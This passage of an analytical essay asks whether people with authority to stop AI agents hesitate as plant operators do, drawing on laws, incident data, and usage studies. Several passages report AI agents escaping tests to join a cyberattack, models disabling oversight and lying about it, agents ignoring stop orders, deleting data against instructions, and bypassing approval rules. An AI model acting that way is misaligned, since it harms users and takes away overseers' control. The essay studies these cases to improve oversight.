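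Paperwork can also make people less ready to stop. In the stop-work procedure that Occupational Health & Safety describes, a stop ends as soon as everyone agrees the job is safe, with no further steps. The United Steelworkers want a form for every stop, even those resolved quickly. The forms would help a company see patterns, but a worker at the end of a long shift might let a small doubt pass to avoid filling one in. The Australian water crews stopped often, perhaps partly because they seldom bothered with formal procedures.

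### Drills, signs and an escalator near Boston

Some people fail to stop a machine because the idea never occurs to them, or because they have never done it and aren't sure what will happen. Drills and publicity address this. The Energy Institute recommends rehearsing shutdowns, and the Piper Alpha inquiry thought joint training would have prevented much of the delay on the neighbouring platforms. But nobody loses any output in a drill, so a crew that promptly shuts down a simulated plant may still hesitate to shut down a real one.

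Publicity appears to have made riders readier to stop an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. During a fatal accident there on 27 February 2026, no rider pressed the stop button in the more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman's clothing on 31 July, another rider stopped it within about two minutes, and she escaped with a hand injury.

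The campaign may well have helped, but there are other explanations:

- WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person directly ahead of the woman pressed the button. In February, people were passing on the staircase alongside.
- News outlets had shown video of the first accident in May, and that could have taught riders about the button without any campaign.
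- The neighbouring city gave similar advice. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) told riders in June to note where the buttons are before they step on.

Chance could also explain the difference. If the campaign had no effect and riders pressed the button promptly in half of all such accidents, one failure followed by one success would still happen a quarter of the time. Prompt stops are also less likely to make the news than deaths, so the February accident may have been unusual. To measure the campaign's effect, the transit authority would need to compare how quickly riders stopped its escalators in many accidents before and after it.

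Publicizing emergency stop buttons also carries a risk, because an abrupt stop can throw people over. Washington's transit authority at first did not advertise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London instead fines people who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. A fine may deter pranks but could also make an honest bystander hesitate.

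### Ranking the remedies by evidence

The evidence is strongest for automatic trips. Engineers can measure how well they work, and voting logic makes people less inclined to bypass them. But automatic trips replace the operator's decision rather than improve it, and they work only for dangers that somebody foresaw and fitted a sensor to detect.

The second factor is having less to lose by stopping. The water crews and the workers at NUMMI stopped often when they had little to lose, but neither group was deciding whether to trip a hazardous plant, and other conditions differed too.

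The third remedy is to fix limits in advance. The aviation figures are the largest body of data on any of these remedies, and they mostly show crews ignoring the limit. However, the few airlines with near-perfect compliance and the grid controllers in Texas suggest that a limit can work when people accept it and can see that they have reached it.

The fourth measure is protection from blame. Operators have said that fear of blame held them back, so removing it ought to help some of them. But there is no good before-and-after comparison, and the pilots' behaviour suggests that protection alone isn't enough. The fifth measure is drills and publicity. The advice to use them is sensible, but there have been too few Boston accidents to measure any effect.

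Legal authority ranks last because nobody has shown that California's rule or any union contract has sped up a shutdown. Dropping it would still be a mistake, because the other remedies that rely on people depend on somebody having that authority. A worker who isn't allowed to shut down a unit gains little from a clear limit or a promise of no blame.

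## Who can stop an AI agent, and what do they do in practice?

Several parties may be able to stop an AI agent. The person who gave it a task can interrupt it, the business running it can switch it off along with all its other agents, and the developer can withdraw the model they depend on. A government may be able to order the developer to withdraw it. These stops differ greatly in how much disruption they cause and in who would be blamed for an unnecessary one.

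### Three kinds of stop-holder

A user watching one agent can stop it with the least disruption. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the user can interrupt with a keystroke, correct the agent and let it carry on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, so a needless interruption usually wastes little work. In early January 2026, only one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Stopping one of those halfway might leave a program partly rewritten, but often only the user would know.

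A business that runs many agents has more to lose from stopping them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes agents that help keep Adobe's pricing and promotional pages up to date in more than 90 countries, and others that do research overnight for Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. If an engineer halted every agent at such a company, prices could go out of date and employees would have to take over work they no longer did themselves. Everyone would know who gave the order, and if the agents had been working properly, the engineer would have to explain the stop to managers, who might have to explain it to customers.

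Withdrawing a model is the most disruptive stop, because it also halts agents that are behaving well. The developer loses revenue and may lose customers to a competitor, and the executives who approved a needless withdrawal would take the blame. If a government orders the withdrawal, the company can tell its customers that it had no choice. The government bears little of the loss, though its officials may face criticism or a lawsuit.

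Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that whoever is technically able to stop a system may be neither its developer nor its owner. A network operator can block one internet address or cut many connections, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader stops may cause more disruption. If an agent escaped without its developer noticing, somebody would first have to find out where it was running and whom to call, and several of these companies might then have to act together.

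Perez recounts a similar case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with each other and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. OpenAI was the obvious party to stop the agents, but until then it apparently didn't know they were behind the attack, so the delay in tracing it is not evidence of reluctance.

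### What the rules require

Few rules specify who must stop an AI system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven had a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes rules for stopping systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the developer, to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Article 26(5) requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to suspend use if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

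The Act as passed in 2024 applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so companies may not have to comply with either article until after the original dates.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the overseer have a stop button but doesn't specify when to press it. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to act when there is "reason" to suspect a risk, but that could mean a 1% chance of harm or a 50% chance, so the deployer still has to choose a threshold. Perez adds that no public authority has power over the button. Many agents, including ordinary coding assistants, probably fall outside the high-risk class that these articles cover.

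#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

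The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
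- a loss of control, which includes the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill wouldn't require a company to stop anything on its own initiative, and it says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. An order has to follow an incident, so a strong suspicion that one was about to happen would not be enough. This limit matters less because an agent that pursues the wrong goal counts as an incident before anyone is hurt. The bill's exclusion of incidents during structured testing is a larger gap. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they escaped, though a lawyer could argue that the test had ended by the time they attacked another company. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system.

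Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill had still not become law in late November. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the next Congress took over, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy had planned his own kill switch bill in September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on that or on two other AI bills in the Senate.

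#### California's executive order

On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and "advance the creation of an AI kill switch". A governor's order directs state agencies and can't by itself put duties on private companies. Perez, writing two weeks later, found that state AI laws required companies to report, assess or disclose things but gave nobody the power to interrupt a running system. Later rules would therefore have to specify who must stop an agent in California, and on what evidence.

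### What stopped harmful AI systems?

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems did harm. He took 1,480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit group, and set aside 80 to develop his questions. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set beforehand. He dropped 187 cases in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

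| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private body stopped the system | 76 | 6% |
| A regulator or government ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
| A technical cut-off stopped it in real time | 32 | 3% |
| No stop: the means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use | 506 | 42% |
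| No stop: the technology to stop it did not exist | 126 | 10% |
| No stop: a stop was available and nobody used it | 340 | 28% |

In 972 cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Perez did not count later stops. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child. The mall docked its robots within days, but the case counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over.

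In 632 of the 972 cases, authority or technology was missing, so reluctance could explain at most the other 340. The coding doesn't show how many of those reluctance does explain, because it didn't record whether anyone who could have stopped the system had seen the danger.

Perez classed 120 incidents as involving agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Something stopped 38 of these incidents (32%), compared with 18% of incidents involving other systems. Of the 82 that nothing stopped, 35 were cases where the authority or technology to stop the system was missing. By subtraction, a stop was available but unused in the other 47, or 57% of the unstopped cases, compared with 35% across all systems.

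That leaves more room for reluctance among agents than the overall result suggests, but it is weak evidence that any reluctance occurred. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agents, and 81 of the 120 incidents involved physical harm, so few of them resemble software agents doing office work. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60% of all cases, and a system's autonomy was among the harder things to code. Like industrial accident files, the database also under-records successful stops.

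### How often do users interrupt their agents?

Anthropic's study of Claude Code avoids the bias of incident reports because it covers ordinary use. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Claude Code at first asked users by default to approve each action. Newer users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic suggests that beginners catch problems when they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their intervention rate is only four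 percentage points higher than newer users', but that is an 80% increase.

Most of these interruptions were not emergency stops. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users also stopped it because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about the task (5%).

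The data are good evidence that people will interrupt an agent when they lose almost nothing by doing so. They can't show whether users were reluctant, because nobody counted the turns that should have been interrupted. An interruption rate of 9% would be high if the agent went wrong in 10% of turns and low if it went wrong in 30%. The study covers one company's product, and Claude itself sorted the reasons. People who found the agent hard to control may also have given up before becoming experienced users.

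Claude Code also paused on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not pause at the right moments. A user who relies on an agent to ask before doing anything serious may also watch it less closely.

### An experiment with a dangerous command

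In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on whether people would refuse a dangerous action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automatic checker blocked 937 of them (89%).

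The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Refusing took one click throughout, so the rate can't have fallen because refusing became harder. Habit is a better explanation, and many testers who approved a dangerous command had probably not read it properly. If so, they approved it because they missed the danger, not because they were reluctant to refuse.

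Refusing a command before it runs also differs from halting an agent that is already working. The testers had no projects of their own at risk and knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. To measure when people halt an agent, an experimenter would have to let the agent run, introduce signs of trouble at a known moment and time the response, while varying how much people would lose by stopping it.

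The company's figures from real use also suggest that users approve requests out of habit. Users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented for approval, so people evidently do push back when they have something substantial to judge. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users bypassed the permission checks from the start.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

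On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, tried to find a fault in a trading system while it kept sending orders to the market. The system was ordinary software, not an AI agent, but it acted much faster than people could follow, so Knight was in a similar position to a business whose agents have started to misbehave. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

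Knight's order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, that could no longer detect when an order had been filled. When trading opened on 1 August, the function kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million.

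Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails identifying the fault, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The screen they were watching didn't show the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped the orders automatically, although Knight had an automatic shutdown for some trading strategies elsewhere in the firm.

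Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router was still running. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average during the failure, so a five-minute check would have cost around $50 million.

Senior staff had noticed something abnormal, but the SEC doesn't report that anyone considered disconnecting the router and held back, or establish who could have ordered it. It found that Knight had no procedures for responding to such an incident, and that its technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The evidence therefore fits missing instructions better than fear of blame. Disconnecting the router would also have held up genuine orders, since the router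 normally handled at least about 1% of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much larger stop took place in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models from every customer. One, Claude Fable 5, was available to the public. The other, Mythos 5, was the same model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

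| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | One user's access to Fable 5 ends |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

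The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it didn't order a shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. With such a check, it could have obeyed the order and kept the models running for American users. Its other models stayed available, which limited the disruption.

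The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that:

- the government's letter gave no details of its concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence;
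- the bypass was narrow, and the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known;
- other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass;
- the same standard, applied to every company, would in effect halt all new releases of the most advanced models.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, fair, based on technical facts and set out in law. It apologised to customers and called the order a "misunderstanding".

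If Anthropic is right, this was close to a false trip. The company later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. That is strong evidence for its view if the Amazon report was the government's only reason to act. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the government has not published the directive or its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew of anything worse.

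The stop was quick for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Willison (2026), a programmer who sent Fable 5 a message every minute that evening, was still getting answers more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived. We can't tell from one person's log when others lost access, or whether Anthropic spent the time questioning the order or carrying it out, so the delay isn't evidence of reluctance. The episode is also poor evidence of what a developer would do without an order, since Anthropic was obeying one it disagreed with.

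Restarting took much longer. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days, somewhat longer than the standoff described in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so some of the disruption continued after the model returned.

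The AI Kill Switch Act might not have allowed this stop, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and Amazon's researchers appear to have found the bypass by testing the model. The government instead used export controls, which don't specify what evidence justifies withdrawing a model or when it may return.

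## Would people with authority to stop AI agents hesitate as plant operators do?

Plant operators and the people who oversee AI agents both have to decide, on uncertain evidence, whether to stop something valuable. The argument that they will behave alike has four steps:

1. Plant operators delay because a false trip is expensive and brings blame, while nobody sees the accident that a correct trip prevented.
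2. Stop-holders for AI agents face the same pattern of costs.
3. They will therefore delay too.
4. A rule that only requires a stop button therefore gives less control over agents than it appears to.

Step 4 could be true even if step 3 is false, because people can also fail to stop an agent when they never notice the problem or when the agent finishes before they can act.

### How much the plant evidence can support

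Some operators, such as the one who let a runaway reaction continue, delay stopping for the reasons in step 1. But we can't tell from accident files how common this is, and many late stops had other causes.

The survey of pilots is the most serious objection to step 1, because fear of company punishment explained so little of what the pilots did. An analogy based on blame alone is therefore weak. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that some people will wait longer than the danger justifies when a stop is expensive and whoever orders it could be blamed.

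### Do stop-holders face the same costs?

Evidence that an agent is misbehaving can be as ambiguous as a damp patch under a pipe. Perez describes agents that drift from their task in small steps that each look sensible. In one study he cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. Such a warning is useful only if someone acts on it, even though the agent has not yet done anything wrong. The evidence may also be false. In other experiments he reviews, AI models disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when questioned.

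Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and 10 go seriously wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1% of the other tasks, will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, with about 111 false alarms for each real one. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, warns that people in this position come to treat alarms as probably false.

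The same paper gives other reasons, besides lost revenue and customers, why a developer might hesitate to withdraw a model. Withdrawal breaks the products that customers have built on the model, which damages the developer's reputation. A contract that guarantees a minimum level of service can add pressure to put a dangerous model back into use. These incentives are plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues don't identify a developer who held back because of them.

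People with authority to stop AI agents also lack agreed limits for when to do so. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. The policies in its original 2024 study all used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. An engineer can't use such a threshold to decide how many strange transactions justify halting a group of agents. Perez found that none of the leading developers' frameworks provided for halting a model already running. The engineer is much like the workers at Richmond, who had no rule for how bad a leak had to be to justify a shutdown.

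People may trust an agent the way operators trust an automatic trip. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some software developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. In a preliminary study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users' oversight often lapsed without their noticing. Both findings make late stops more likely, but neither supports step 3, which is about reluctance.

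### Do people avoid stops that are costly to restart from?

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, writes that people tend to avoid an emergency stop and let the automated process run, because stopping can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart. As an alternative, he proposes "intervenability", which means that users can temporarily change what an automated system is doing without shutting it down.

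He gives no data for the claim about emergency stops, and the only work he cites there is about workarounds, unofficial ways of getting a job done. He derived his levels of intervention from theory and didn't study them empirically. He explains that evidence is scarce because the problems that call for an intervention are exceptional, so experimenters can't easily anticipate or reproduce them.

His main example fits the claim poorly. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes automatically to prevent a collision, and it can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the highway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off in these situations and occasionally forget to switch it back on. They are willing to use an off switch, and they use it to bypass a safety device to avoid interrupting the journey, much as the refinery operators did when they closed the steam valves on their furnace purge.

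Herrmann recommends a button that suspends the assistant for a set time, after which it comes back on by itself. That works for a safety device, because the timer restores the protection. But a faulty agent would be dangerous again once it restarted, so a pause should last until somebody has checked the agent and chosen to resume it.

### When pausing costs almost nothing

The best objection to step 2 is that many AI agents are easy to pause. Operators can't safely pause a refinery unit full of hot oil while they think, but many software agents can stop between two actions and continue later. Claude Code's users interrupt it routinely. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people sometimes stop an agent before it has made any mistake, especially when they would not be able to undo a mistake and have already had to repeat the task. The analogy with plant operators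 predicts that they would hesitate instead.

Someone with authority to stop AI agents can also stop one and leave thousands running, whereas a refinery operator often has to shut down a whole unit to isolate one pipe. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident. If only the user sees the pause, nobody else can blame him for it.

But pausing can do harm. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and somebody has to deal with each of them. For example, an agent might be paused after telling a warehouse to ship an order but before charging the customer. That would be a nuisance with one agent, but with 10,000 it could take days to sort out, and the manager who ordered the pause would have to explain why.

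### Three decisions to stop

The two thresholds for plant trips also apply to stopping AI agents. A stop becomes worth its cost at C/L, and a person who cares only about blame would stop at b/(b + m). All the figures in the table are invented.

| | A user pauses one coding agent | A manager halts every agent serving customers | A developer withdraws its flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless stop (C) | $10 | $200,000 | $1 billion |
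| Loss if the danger is real and nobody stops (L) | $10,000 | $20 million | $200 billion |
| Stopping is worth its cost above (C/L) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Blame for a missed stop compared with a needless one (m to b) | No blame for a pause | 10 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Someone who cared only about blame would stop above | 0% | 9% | 25% |

The user has no reason to wait once the probability reaches 0.1%, because he bears both losses himself and nobody blames him for pausing. If he pauses late, he probably hasn't noticed the problem or has misjudged it.

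The manager's position is closer to a plant operator's. When the chance of a loss is between 1% and 9%, the company would be better off if she halted the agents, but she is personally safer if she waits. The risk that halting does harm justifies a little of that caution. If halting had a 0.5% chance of causing a loss as large as L, the right threshold would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

For the executive deciding whether to withdraw the flagship model, the two thresholds are 0.5% and 25%. The table assumes that blame for a needless withdrawal is relatively heavy because everyone would see it and know who approved it. A failure to withdraw the model when necessary might stay hidden for months, and customers, regulators and other developers could share the blame. But an executive who let a $200 billion disaster happen might be ruined. If the blame for that were 199 times the blame for a needless withdrawal,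 the thresholds would be equal and the decision model would predict no hesitation.

Even if blame played no part, the company would have a reason to wait, because it might not bear the whole loss. If it would pay only $20 billion of the $200 billion, withdrawing the model would be worthwhile for the company only when the chance of the loss exceeded 5%, a threshold ten times higher than it should be. An executive who faithfully served the shareholders would therefore still withdraw the model too late for everybody else.

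So the model predicts that hesitation will grow as stops become more expensive and more visible. Expense matters mainly because the person who orders an expensive stop is held more accountable for it. The analogy with plant operators is therefore weakest for individual users, who make most of the decisions to stop an agent. It is strongest for developers, though they rarely have to make that decision.

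### Is there time to check first?

A manager who sees something odd would usually want an engineer to look at it before she halts anything. Suppose the probability that the fault is real is 3%, three times the simple threshold, and a ten-minute check would always show whether it is. Whether she should wait for the check depends on how fast a real fault would cause damage.

| Chance that a real fault does its damage in any one minute | Chance that it does so during the check | Average cost of checking first | Cost of halting now | Better choice |
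|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | $35,000 | $200,000 | Check |
| 4% | 34% | $205,000 | $200,000 | Almost equal |
| 20% | 89% | $536,000 | $200,000 | Halt |

If the fault is slow, the manager is right to take ten minutes to check, and it would be wrong to call her reluctant. But the same delay is a serious error if the fault is fast, and she may not know which kind she has, because that is part of what the engineer would be finding out.

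If she can freeze the agents during the check for $5,000, and the freeze works, she no longer faces the dilemma. Freezing, checking and then halting only if the fault is real costs $11,000 on average, less than any other option in the table. Freezing would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a real fault was above about 0.025%, a fortieth of the threshold for a full halt. Few plants have a comparable option. A company that built such a pause for its agents would remove much of the reason to expect its managers to behave like plant operators.

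### Agents that finish before anyone can hesitate

Some agents do their damage too quickly for a person to stop them, so whether that person would hesitate makes no difference. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 publicly reported incidents. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

In other cases, people tried to stop the agent and failed. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw start deleting her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. At an Australian telecommunications company, an agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to halt it.

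Wang and colleagues classed 242 of the incidents as high-autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead. In 54 of these, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it. In 17, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control back to a person failed. An incident could fall into both groups, so together they cover between 22% and 29% of the high-autonomy cases. The study uses public reports, so these percentages don't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

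None of the study's 12 types of failure covers a person who saw the danger and could have stopped the agent but held off. This is only slight evidence against step 3, because the researchers classified what the reports showed and deliberately avoided inferring anyone's state of mind. They would probably have classified a hesitant user under another type.

These cases count against relying on the analogy alone. A safety programme aimed at making people with authority to stop agents more willing to use it would not have helped the company that lost its database, and the director at Meta was trying to stop her agent from the start.

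### What a stop button leaves undecided

The evidence for step 4 is stronger than for step 3. A stop button helps if somebody notices the problem in time and is willing to press the button, and if the button works. Requiring a working button addresses only the last of these conditions.

Perez reaches a similar conclusion from the law. He argues that rules for stopping a technology have to settle what it is technically possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in that judgement. A rule that only requires a stop button would cover just the technical part, leaving the manager in the worked example to choose her own threshold anywhere between 1% and 9%.

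A stop button is still worth requiring. A reliable one might have saved most of the Meta director's email, and limits or promises of no blame don't help a person who has no way to stop the agent. Requiring a button might also lead a company to decide who should press it. Step 4 is consistent with this, because it claims only that requiring a button gives less control than it appears to.

### Which plant remedies carry over?

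Preset triggers can also be used for AI agents if a company can find something to measure that changes before the damage is done. The company might halt a group of agents when they delete more than a set number of records in an hour or start contacting unfamiliar servers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high one for shutting the model down. The formula also gives a lower threshold for mild responses, because their C is small.

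They illustrate the idea with an invented incident. At about 1 a.m., a model starts giving answers unrelated to its users' questions. Once users have marked more than 3% of the answers unsatisfactory, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. Because she was given that authority in advance, nobody has to find a senior person willing to decide. But the essential customers keep receiving faulty answers until the shutdown.

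Automatic suspension is the only one of these remedies that could work within nine seconds, and only if it blocks the action or reacts almost at once. It also has to be outside the agent's control. A Replit coding agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against other considerations and may override it. Permissions can fail too. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve a change, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

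A more reliable method is to cut off what the agent needs to act. Perez explains that a model only produces requests, which ordinary software then carries out. If that software loses its password or connection, the agent can't use them, whatever the model requests. Companies would also have to keep false suspensions rare, or staff would start bypassing the system. Requiring two of three monitors to agree might help, but if all three use the same AI model and make the same mistakes, it would help less than it does with pressure sensors.

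Partial stops need controls that can separate the dangerous activity from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues list several measures short of a shutdown:

- blocking particular users;
- limiting how much the model can produce in an hour;
- removing one of its capabilities;
- prohibiting high-risk uses.

Wang and colleagues found few such controls in practice. When a tool from the design company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole tool because it had no narrower control. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer for a similar reason. A partial stop can also fail to address the danger, as reducing the feed did at Richmond. If agents run on several companies' computers, halting them in one place may leave them running in another.

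Protection from blame is harder to transfer, because the blame comes from different people. An employee mostly needs the backing of managers. Herrmann thinks it obvious that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's output only if their organisation supports them, though he offers no evidence. He also wants staff to record why they intervened and managers to assess whether each intervention was reasonable. Such reviews could recreate the second-guessing that deterred the chemical plant operator.

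An internal promise does little to protect a developer from blame by customers and investors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contracts that permit emergency restrictions and make exceptions to service guarantees during them. This would reduce the legal cost of withdrawing a model, but customers could still leave for a competitor that kept its model running. The paper therefore recommends that developers and regulators agree on a common approach. This is sensible, but no evidence yet shows that it would make anyone act sooner.

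Making an agent easy to stop can also let an impostor stop it, a problem plants seldom have. A plant's emergency shutdown button is usually in a locked control room, but an agent may take orders through a messaging service. In a case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give away its administrative privileges. An agent should therefore check who is ordering a stop, but the check must not delay a genuine order.

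### An experiment that could refute the analogy

Researchers could test step 3 by asking people to supervise simulated agents and varying how much they lose by stopping them. They might recruit 256 people who oversee agents at work and have each spend two hours watching a group of agents that handle customer orders. Participants would earn a bonus for completed orders and lose most of it if a real fault caused damage.

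Signs of trouble would appear in stages. The experimenters would fix the odds, so that the fault was real in, say, 1% of cases after the first sign, 5% after the second and 30% after the third. Participants would learn these odds in training. The experimenters could then calculate the best moment to stop in each condition and measure how much later people acted. A higher restart cost justifies waiting for more evidence, and without this calculation the experimenters would mistake that waiting for reluctance.

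The experimenters would assign participants at random to four groups of 64:

| | Needless stops stay private | Participants must explain needless stops to a senior manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents resume at once** | Group A | Group B |
| **Restarting takes 15 minutes of earning time** | Group C | Group D |

Groups of this size would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two of them. The manager's review doesn't change the bonus, so it doesn't change the best moment to stop. If people in group D stopped later than people in group C, the likely reason would be that they expected to have to explain themselves.

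The study would also have to separate hesitation from failure to notice. *Looks Fine to Me*, a partial model for this, recorded where 36 people looked, what they did and how they responded physically as they worked with a coding agent that was sometimes correct, sometimes subtly wrong and sometimes visibly failing. Eye-tracking can show whether someone looked at a warning, but not whether they understood it, so the new study could also ask half its participants to rate the danger every few minutes. Comparing them with the other half would show whether being asked for ratings made people quicker to stop.

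The analogy predicts the longest unjustified delay in group D and the shortest in group A. Several results would count against it:

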